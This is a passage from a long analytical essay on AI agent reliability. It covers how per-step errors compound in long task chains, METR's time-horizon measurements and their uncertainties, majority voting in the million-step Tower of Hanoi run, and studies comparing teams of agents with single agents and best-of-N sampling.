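
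Retries of the same model often fail in the same way. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

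An average doesn't show this pattern, so researchers also report the chance that several runs of the same task all succeed (pass^k for k runs). An agent with a 50% chance on every task would succeed four times out of four on only 6% of them, and at least once on 94%. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on its mixed third of tasks, its average would also be 50%, but it would succeed four times out of four on 35% of all tasks and at least once on 65%. A customer would find this agent more dependable than its average suggests, but a harness that relies on retries would gain less from it. A chain made of copies of one model can therefore be very reliable on some errands and almost always fail on others of the same length.

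Retrying also requires that the failed attempt left everything as it was. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, the verifier can report the mistake but can't take the email back. Paying a bill is worse, because if the page freezes just after the agent clicks "Pay", the agent may not be able to tell whether the payment went through, and trying again may pay the bill twice. Checking the draft or the amount before the click is a sensible precaution, but it misses errors that happen afterwards. If three of the 20 steps can't be checked or repeated, the chain's success rate drops from 86% to 76%, and the failures do more damage.

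METR's tasks contain little of this. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin points out differences from real work that METR itself had listed. A program can score every task, the agent never deals with other agents, it seldom has to economise on a limited resource, and very few tasks are "punishing". An agent that does well on them has therefore mostly worked where mistakes do little harm.

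### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors may also not be independent, because what an agent has already done can affect its later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment designed to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. The researchers gave models a table that matched words to numbers. Each turn, they named words to look up, and the model had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge the model needed.

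Most of the models got the first turn right every time. Without written reasoning, however, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the main test, had the correct total less than half the time by the fifteenth turn. As the multiplication argument predicts, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were almost as accurate on a single turn. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which the argument doesn't predict.

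One possible cause was the growing length of the record, and another was the mistakes in it. To test the second, the researchers edited the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. A language model continues the text it is given, and a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering largely did. Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

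This is a fairly good argument for some kinds of chaining. An agent that starts with a clean context window and receives only the current total doesn't see the earlier mistakes. But if that total is wrong, every later total will be wrong too, however well the new agent adds. In the Lisbon errand, an agent that receives "fare: €410" can't discover that the real fare was €140 unless it also gets the receipt.

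The task is much tidier than office work, but it is unusually unforgiving because each turn depends completely on the one before, and nothing on the screen would alert the model to a wrong total. An agent on a booking site gets more help, since the site will usually reject an impossible date.

### A million moves without an error

The best result for long chains comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.8% of moves right would make its first mistake, on average, after about 500 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution with no wrong moves, using a system called MAKER and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini.

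MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the rule for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the position that results. The system asks for several such replies and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of any other. If a single reply is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), then an answer that has to lead by k votes is right with probability

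1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

At p = 99.8% and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about eight in a billion, so a solution of a million moves succeeds about 99% of the time. At p = 99% with the same k, it succeeds only about 34% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies a model's existing reliability but can't substitute for it. If p is below a half and the wrong votes agree, voting makes a wrong decision more likely.

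Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move. After that, the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts for independent votes. But a few moves took many more rounds than the others, a sign that the agents were making the same mistake on them. MAKER tries to limit such shared errors by "red-flagging", which discards replies that are unusually long or in the wrong format before they are counted as votes, since a rambling reply probably comes from confused reasoning.

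*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* presents the run as proof that systems of language models can scale to very long tasks. The run does refute the idea that a small error rate per step must eventually ruin any long chain. But the puzzle has features that websites mostly lack. The researchers knew the steps in advance and put the rule for choosing them in the prompt. A few numbers describe the whole position, so a new agent has all the information it needs. Every position has exactly one correct next move, so a program can count matching votes. The position also doesn't change while the agents vote.

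On an airline's website, the agent has to work out the steps itself. Two good agents may reasonably click on different things, so their votes can split even when neither is wrong. Prices can also change between one vote and the next. Agents could still vote on a proposed click before the harness carries it out, which might well be worthwhile for a step like "Pay". A harness could also try risky steps on a copy of the virtual machine, as MACU can copy a browser with a search open, but it can't copy the computers that hold the airline's and the bank's records. The closest everyday equivalents to the puzzle are probably jobs such as transferring ten thousand records from one database to another under fixed rules. People are paid to do such jobs, so the result has some use outside puzzles, but most of the difficulty of the average errand is in deciding what to do next, and in the puzzle a rule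 tells every agent exactly that.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR calls T, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, the agent's 50% *time horizon*. Task length is the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be a single coherent piece of work. It would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same rule many of the combined errands in Odysseys would count as several short tasks.

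Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart and noted that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), gives that model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours.

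The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis change the result. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

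Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance.

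Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. Ord's 2025 figure was seven months. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both results matter for chains, because a model that can't tell a good design from a bad one can't verify a step that produces designs.

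METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and security. None of these figures measures computer use, and METR's page of current horizons has no separate entry for agents that click and type. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in programming is therefore very weak evidence of how long a task the same model could finish in a browser.

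Even within AI companies, horizons on real work look much shorter. Using company figures, Naam estimated that agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of the time. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR generally times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. But OpenAI's agents were newer than Mythos Preview, so the remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between tidy tasks and ordinary ones.

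### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Near the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate is still a usable rule of thumb. Further away it fits badly, and Ord has given it up. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), was persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the agent's chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The two curves agree at the 50% horizon and move apart on either side of it. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a declining rate (κ = 0.6) raises the chance of completing a 48-hour task from about 6% to 20%, but it also makes the tasks that the agent can do dependably much shorter:

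| Required reliability | Longest task, constant rate (κ = 1) | Longest task, declining rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The bottom row is not very reliable. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord concluded that horizons at a 99% success rate are deeply uncertain, though much useful work requires that success rate.

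Real work deviates from the half-life model in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks twice as long. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March they completed 23% and 13%, and the model would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. For much shorter tasks, the model overestimates success. A 46% success rate at around three hours implies 80% at about 50 minutes, but Naam estimates that agents reach 80% at 16 minutes. However, the mix of tasks probably changes with their length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, so a few more monitoring jobs among the long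 tasks would make the decline look slow.

The same problem affects METR's curve. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, with a constant failure rate on each. If its half-life is one hour on the hard kind and eight hours on the easy kind, it succeeds on 38% of all four-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant too, squaring that would give its success rate at eight hours, about 15%. The true figure is 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to decline, though it doesn't decline on any single task. Ord warned of this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that measuring the curve more precisely can't fix the problem. Success rates like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises during each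 task.

Repeated runs can help tell these apart. If the failure rate on each task is constant, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. In METR's data it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Runs of the same task also have the same outcome more often than the half-life model predicts. Zhao reports that in 83% of the sets of runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

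Taken at face value, the factor of 2.3 to 2.4 corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 within each task, which means the failure rate rises as the agent goes on. Ord and Hamilton inferred the opposite. Zhao does not take the factor at face value, because runs that share the same faulty infrastructure would also agree too often. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the conclusion holds when Zhao compares only runs from different batches, but in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI, since some two-hour tasks may be trivial for a model and others impossible, for reasons unrelated to their length.

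A chain's success depends on how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose a single agent completes a job half the time, and the job is instead split into four equal parts for four fresh agents, with perfect hand-overs. If the failure rate is constant, the chain also succeeds half the time. If the rate falls during a task (κ = 0.6), each new agent starts again where the rate is highest, and the chain succeeds only 30% of the time. If it rises (κ = 1.6), each agent finishes before the rate climbs as high as it would for a single agent, and the chain succeeds 74% of the time.

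There is evidence for both effects. In Shen and colleagues' study, new agents made about twice as many tool errors in their first two steps as later on, which favours keeping one agent on the job. But in the running-total experiment, models without written reasoning became less accurate the longer they continued. Zhang and colleagues' agents also completed a few more tasks by taking turns on one machine than a single agent did alone, though they took many more actions. Zhao thinks only experiments that run the same task at several lengths can separate a changing failure rate from a changing mix of tasks. For computer use, such an experiment could give an agent 5, 20 and 80 near-identical expense claims to file and record where in each run the first uncorrected mistake occurs.

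## Can a team do what none of its members can?

Five agents working for an hour cost about five times as much as one. If the five succeed more often, they may have helped each other, or the extra money may have paid for more attempts. Only the first explanation supports the idea that a team can have abilities its members lack, and many published gains from teams of agents could be explained either way.

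### What a team should have to beat

Suppose an agent completes a certain task in 30% of its runs. If five copies try it separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

If one agent completes a task 30% of the time, five agents working separately have about an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the runs are independent and that a verifier, such as a set of tests, can pick out a successful one. A team of five that succeeded 60% of the time would therefore do twice as well as one agent, but worse than five agents that never communicated. Researchers call running separate attempts and selecting the best one *best-of-N sampling*. It is the simplest way to use many agents, since nobody has to organise them.

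A fair test would also compare the team with a single agent given the whole team's budget. If the team has five agents, the single agent could work five times as long. Koh and colleagues partly did this by letting their single computer-use agent start over up to eight times, but most comparisons of computer-use teams have given the single agent one ordinary run.

"Equal cost" also depends on what is counted. A team can take the same number of actions as the system it is compared with but write twice as much text deciding on them. The studies below differ in whether they equalise actions, model calls, hours or dollars.

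### Equal budgets on short tasks

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Its current version tests 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement; the first tested 180, according to Google's summary (Kim and Liu, 2026). The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from the GPT-5 generation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of small team: isolated agents whose answers a program joined together, agents with a manager, peers who debated, and agents with both a manager and messages between peers.

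The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Test | One agent | Isolated agents | Manager and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an entry-level analyst's tasks) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
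| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Averaged over all the tests and kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect (−0.3%). But on the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the manager combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

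A single agent can craft a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the grid, and craft the wall. The managed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the team used its budget on a discussion that was longer than the task.

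That budget was very small, about 4,800 tokens per trial, roughly the length of a magazine article. Single agents took about 7 turns, and teams with a manager took about 28. The researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn, enough for a sentence.

The budgets may not have been equal. Over all six tests, managed teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps both had the same allowance and the teams used more of it. If so, the teams did no better than single agents on five of the six tests, despite using more tokens.

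The researchers also found that teams seldom helped where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This result held up best in their statistical checks, but it has exceptions. On WorkBench, for example, debating peers raised the score from 63% to 66%. The formula they fitted to all the results explains only about 37% of the variation among configurations not used to fit it. It picks the best arrangement for 87% of those configurations, but they come from the same six tests, and it predicts success rates poorly on an unfamiliar test.

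In this work, isolated agents "amplified errors" 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a manager. The current version of the paper explains that these figures estimate, from the agents' token records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and Liu describe them as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which sounds as if isolated agents fail seventeen times as often as single agents. They failed about 1.2 times as often, 63% of the time compared with 53%. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, this error measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

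Managers caught some errors. Agents working alone forgot something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for agents with a manager. But the agents working alone were a weak baseline, because the program that joined their answers never compared them or chose the best. This study therefore provides little evidence about how a team compares with proper best-of-N sampling.

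### A critic that never changed anything

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, asked whether giving agents different roles is worth the extra model calls. Their team had a planner that set sub-goals, an executor that acted and a critic that stepped in when the executor got stuck. All three used the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers did not train further. They improved only the instructions, using a program that tried many rewordings, and allowed the single agent and the team the same total number of model calls for this search.

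On 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, better instructions raised the single agent's success rate from 65.7% to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9%, which is only two more tasks and could be chance, and it made 32 calls per task compared with the single agent's 18. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent scored 0.245, but with 80 tasks this difference could also be chance.

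The run records show why the roles added so little. The search for better instructions produced useful ones for the executor but left the planner's and critic's blank, so those two used their defaults. Over the test, the planner responded 537 times and the critic 163 times, but the critic never changed what the executor did.

This is a good argument against adding roles merely because a human team would have them, but it is weaker evidence against teams in general. The team and the single agent got different results on only 16 of the 134 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage of five points. With a model this small in both roles, the critic may also have added no information that the executor didn't already have.

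### Five agents that kept a common log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid-world games in which the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and what the player learns on one level helps on the next. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it completed fewer than 1% of its attempts when working alone, so any help from teamwork would be easy to see.

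Their teams had no manager and no roles. Each agent had its own context window, but all could read and add to a common log. An agent began by claiming an approach that no other agent had taken, then posted what it found and the evidence for it. Under its instructions, it could switch to another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own.

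Park and colleagues ran 64 single agents on each of the 25 public games. If s of n runs succeed, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On the game FT09, 6 of 64 runs succeeded, so three separate agents would have had a 26% chance. Teams of three solved it in 90% of their trials.

Teams of five solved 8.0% of all the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the teams' average took 33 separate agents and about 4.9 times as many tokens. All the teams' successes came from four games, where the solve rate rose from 13.8% to 50%.

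One of the four, LP85, is the closest thing in this literature to a team doing what its members can't. None of the 64 single agents solved it, while teams of five solved it in 65% of 20 trials. Luck can't explain this. If a single agent had a 4.6% chance of solving it, 64 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, but five such agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time. Even with five times the usual number of actions, as many as the whole team had, no more than 10% of single agents cleared any given level of LP85.

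Teams lost their advantage when five agents had to share one agent's normal allowance of actions. None of these teams got past the first level of LP85, and they did worse than a single agent with the same allowance. Separate agents also did better than communicating ones until each agent had written around 400,000 tokens.

Park and colleagues mention that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, now succeeds easily on this benchmark. The team of agents solved a game that no single copy of Sonnet 4.6 could, but its average was only 8%, and within months the newer model was doing much better alone.

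### Passing progress on

Park and colleagues think talking helped because the games have stages. Suppose a task takes two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs five and then one. Working separately, each takes six hours. If A can give B its result after the first hour, they finish in two hours.

In general, if agent i needs time X_ij for stage j, then

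T_separate = min over i of (Σ_j X_ij)

T_team = Σ_j (min over i of X_ij)

A team can finish a task quickly if each stage has a member who is quick at it, even when no single member is quick at every stage, as one would have to be if the agents worked separately. The formulas assume that passing on a result takes no time and that everyone can tell when a stage is complete.

The advantage of a communicating team over separate agents grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, each taking one agent an hour on average, with completion equally likely at every moment. In five hours, a single agent has about a 3% chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one of five separate agents finishes is about 15%. A communicating team of five finishes more than 99.9% of the time, but this falls to 54% if its members all copy each other's ideas, so that the five behave like two.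 With only one stage, the team and the separate agents have the same chance of finishing, so communication gains nothing.

Real agents don't behave as neatly as this model assumes, and Park and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. But the results of one of their other experiments fit it well. The agents had to write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The best earlier program filled 89.4% of the space on average. In three hours, the best of 60 single agents reached 88.3%, and the best of 20 teams of three, using the same total agent-hours, reached 94.5%.

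In that team, the first agent had the idea of placing each tile where it touched as many others as possible. Its version was slow, and its score hardly changed for half an hour. The second agent read the first agent's message, rebuilt the method without looking at the code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of every tile. The third added credit for touching the walls. An agent working alone with the first agent's idea and slow program would probably have stayed at about the same score.

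Another team, of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Its best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of the agents working separately and 2,461 for the best human entry. Late in the run, one agent had a 1,993-byte version that was no longer in the lead, so best-of-N sampling would have discarded it. The agent combined it with part of a rival's design and took the lead at 1,960 bytes. This was a single team, and the packing result is the best of twenty, so neither result shows how a typical team would do.

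Communication didn't help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One Sonnet agent completed 52.5%, the better of two separate agents 62.4%, and a team of two 60.7%. The official tests run only after the agents have finished, and the checks agents can run themselves are often incomplete. In a mailing-list setup task, the public test covers joining the list, while the official one also covers leaving it and receiving announcements. An agent that passes the public test can't tell when its partner's version is better. Park and colleagues warn that they ran too few trials to be sure of the cause. The two agents in a team also had to share one machine, while separate agents produced two results for the grader to choose from.

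### Ten teams of ten

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a hundred agents usually do better divided into separate teams than as one large team. The twelve tasks were long optimisation problems, such as writing faster code for graphics chips, each with a program that scores the result. The agents ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B and mostly had twelve hours. Members of a team shared a forum where they could post and read notes.

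When 100 agents were split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Wang and colleagues had the resources to run a single team of 100 on only four tasks. The ten smaller teams beat the team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%.

They explain this with a formula for the best of N results. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they vary, the expected best is approximately

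μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The mean adds its full value to the result. The second part, the gain from trying many times, grows very slowly, and by this formula going from 10 tries to 100 multiplies it by only about 1.4. Organising the agents into teams of ten cuts the number of tries by a factor of ten, which reduces that gain rather little. Teams do better overall if working together raises the mean by more than this loss.

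In one task, the agents had to write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, for a score out of 100. The predictions in the table use exact values because the approximation √(2 ln N) is too high when N is this small. For 100 tries, it gives 3.03, while the exact value is 2.51.

| | Mean score (μ) | Spread (σ) | Tries with 100 agents | Predicted best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
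| One agent | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Team of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

A team's score is its best member's score, so a team of ten would average higher than one agent even if its members never talked. The best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Therefore, about 17 of the 27 points between one agent and a team of ten come from extra tries, and about 10 come from the forum.

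One team of 100 has no second term because it is a single try. It can win only with a much higher mean, but the mean fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying is useful in a small team, but in a large one it leaves a hundred agents exploring the same idea. The forum may also have contributed, since its index no longer listed all the older posts in the largest teams. Running 100 agents separately was not always the right alternative to one large team. On the network task, two teams of 50 both got a perfect score.

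On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicts whether teams will win. It does badly when many runs fail outright or when scores bunch up below a ceiling, because the scores then don't resemble a bell curve.

The largest gain came from filling gaps in a long mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The best of 100 separate agents filled 19% of the gaps, and the best of ten teams filled 55%. A filled gap stays filled and any team member can use it, so the task is very close to the staged task in Park and colleagues' model. At the other extreme, teams did slightly worse than separate agents on a chip-programming task, where almost every attempt scored zero and the agents had little to share.

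Working in teams helped less with a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams kept a clear lead on only two. On the Lean task, where teams of the weaker model had nearly tripled the score, separate agents scored about a point higher than teams. Still, teams of the small Qwen model did better on four of eight tasks than five agents costing the same and running GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model.

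Other experiments suggest that fairly small teams work best. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams running an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved as they grew to seven agents and got worse beyond that. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents use to build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, though the total kept rising as the team grew.

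### When a manager gets in the way

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, while the workers received no messages from each other. On the three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and the separate agents. In one task, which was to locate a source of groundwater pollution from well measurements, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the forum teams averaged 76.5.

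Workers had to wait for the manager, and they learned of each other's discoveries only if the manager passed them on. The pollution task also didn't require a division of labour, since every agent could attempt the whole problem. Managers did best on the finance tasks, where the parts were separate and somebody had to put them together. Cursor's projects had a similar reason to use planners, because hundreds of agents can't all write the same component.

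Teams have a harder time when a problem needs dividing but its parts affect each other. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, had agents plan routes for robots that share a floor. Each agent controlled three robots and could easily send one into the path of another agent's. A program checked every proposal against the whole plan and reported to each agent which collisions its robots had caused, so that it could avoid them next time. With this information, a team of three agents found routes without collisions in every run, and the routes were better than those of a single agent that planned for all the robots. Without it, the team rarely avoided collisions, even though the program still rejected bad proposals.

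Ilin and Richtárik didn't hold total resources equal, and they acknowledge that a team uses more. They also prove, more generally, when such a team will keep improving its plan. Roughly, whenever the plan is not yet the best possible, some agent must be able to improve it by changing only its own part, and the improvements available this way must be a reasonable share of the remaining possible gain. The proof doesn't cover problems where two agents must change their parts together. For example, two programmers may each own half of an interface, and any change to one half breaks the program until the other half changes too. A single agent that controlled both halves could change them together.

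### What the companies report

Large AI companies now offer teams of agents as a setting. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced one called "ultra", which runs four agents by default. According to OpenAI's developer guide, these work as a manager with subagents. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a later version of the command-line test.

| Test | Model | One agent | Several agents |
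|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where the company reports its tests of the model. The gains look small because the single agents were already very good, but the teams failed on between 17% and 28% fewer tasks than the single agents.

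OpenAI says the extra agents use more tokens but give better results in less time. It also ran BrowseComp with 16 agents. The saved time may be worth the price to a customer with a deadline. But neither company compares its team with four separate runs of the same agent, or with one agent that uses as many tokens, so it is unclear from the scores whether the agents helped each other.

The scores allow a rough comparison between adding agents and using a better model. On BrowseComp, the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 84.4% working alone. Moving to GPT-5.6 Sol added 6 points, and using four agents added another 1.8. On Terminal-Bench, the new model and the extra agents each added about 3 points.

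### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different token budgets. By the end of Park and colleagues' experiment, a team of five had written about 24 million tokens, so each member had used roughly a thousand times as many as a whole trial in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Park and colleagues' teams were still behind at 400,000 tokens per agent. With budgets of a few thousand tokens, they would presumably have looked as bad as most of the teams in the earlier study.

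The finance teams gained on that small budget because splitting the work between the news and the company filings helps from the start. Building on other agents' discoveries takes longer to help, because one agent must first make a discovery and the others need enough budget left to use it.

Feedback during the work accounts for another part. The games, the tile packing and most of Wang and colleagues' tasks gave agents a score they could check as they worked, while Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave the official result only at the end. Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks also had no official score until the deadline, although agents could run their own tests. Ten teams of ten won clearly on one of these and lost narrowly on the other, so working as a team can still help when the official score comes late. In general, though, a verifier that only picks the winner at the end helps separate agents as much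 as it helps a team. To benefit from each other, agents need to know during the work which unfinished results are worth copying.

Teams also need a task of the right difficulty for the model. They do best when a single agent makes some progress and then gets stuck. They don't help when one agent nearly always succeeds, or when no agent makes any progress to share. The right difficulty changes as models improve, which is why teamwork helped Qwen but not DeepSeek on the Lean task. The Navier–Stokes problem seems to have been the right difficulty for OpenAI's agents, which also had an enormous budget.

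### Searching, booking and filing

Ordinary web tasks meet some of these conditions, and searching for a flight to Lisbon meets most of them. Different agents can try different airlines and dates, a fare of €140 is plainly better than one of €210, and an agent that finds Tuesdays are cheap can tell the others. Collecting facts from many websites is similar, because an obscure fact is often hard to find but easy to confirm. Even so, the measured gains are modest. On BrowseComp-Plus, having agents debate as peers raised the success rate from 32% to 35%, and using a manager agent didn't raise it.

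Filing the expense form meets almost none of them. It is short, each page depends on the one before, and an error in the claim may not show up on the website until the end, or until a week later. A good single agent will usually succeed anyway. Working alone, Lu and colleagues' web agent completed 87% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which leaves little room for additional agents to improve the result.

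Web tasks also have a difficulty that the experiments avoid. Best-of-N sampling produces many results and keeps only one. Discarding 99 packing programs does no harm, but five agents can't each buy a ticket and let a verifier choose the best purchase. They can each search as often as they like, but only one of them should book.

Teams of agents may be better suited to long office projects than to single errands. Preparing a market report over several days involves many searches, drafts that other agents can improve, and enough time for the benefits of teamwork to make up for the effort of coordinating. But such work is seldom scored, so the agents would need some way to judge whether a new draft is better than the last. METR's latest results suggest that they can't always judge this themselves.

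### General models in every seat

All of these teams consisted of general language models, and in most teams every member was a copy of the same model. LP85 therefore shows that several copies of a general model can get further together than one copy can with the same total number of actions, but not that agents with narrow skills can combine to form a general one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested 13 teams of mixed models on BrowseComp-Plus. Under a manager, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. When the models debated as peers, the mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and the paper attributes most of that gain to the stronger member. But the models differed mainly in overall ability rather than in their specialties. A weaker general model brings few skills that a stronger one lacks, so the experiment isn't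 a fair test of the mosaic that Imas and colleagues describe.

The way the successful teams worked is another reason not to assume that teams of narrow specialists would get the same results. In the tile-packing run, the second agent read a few sentences about counting contacts, saw why the idea was good, wrote its own version and worked out how to make it fast. It could do this because it was a capable programmer that understood the whole problem. A specialist that knew only how to rotate tiles could have received the same message and been unable to use it.

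## Does skill at computer tasks carry over to whole jobs?

Researchers mostly test agents, alone or in teams, on separate tasks chosen and described in advance. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, remembering what went wrong last month and taking responsibility for the result. Many people who expect computer-use agents to lead to general capability assume that skill at these tasks will carry over to whole jobs.

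### One interface for every program

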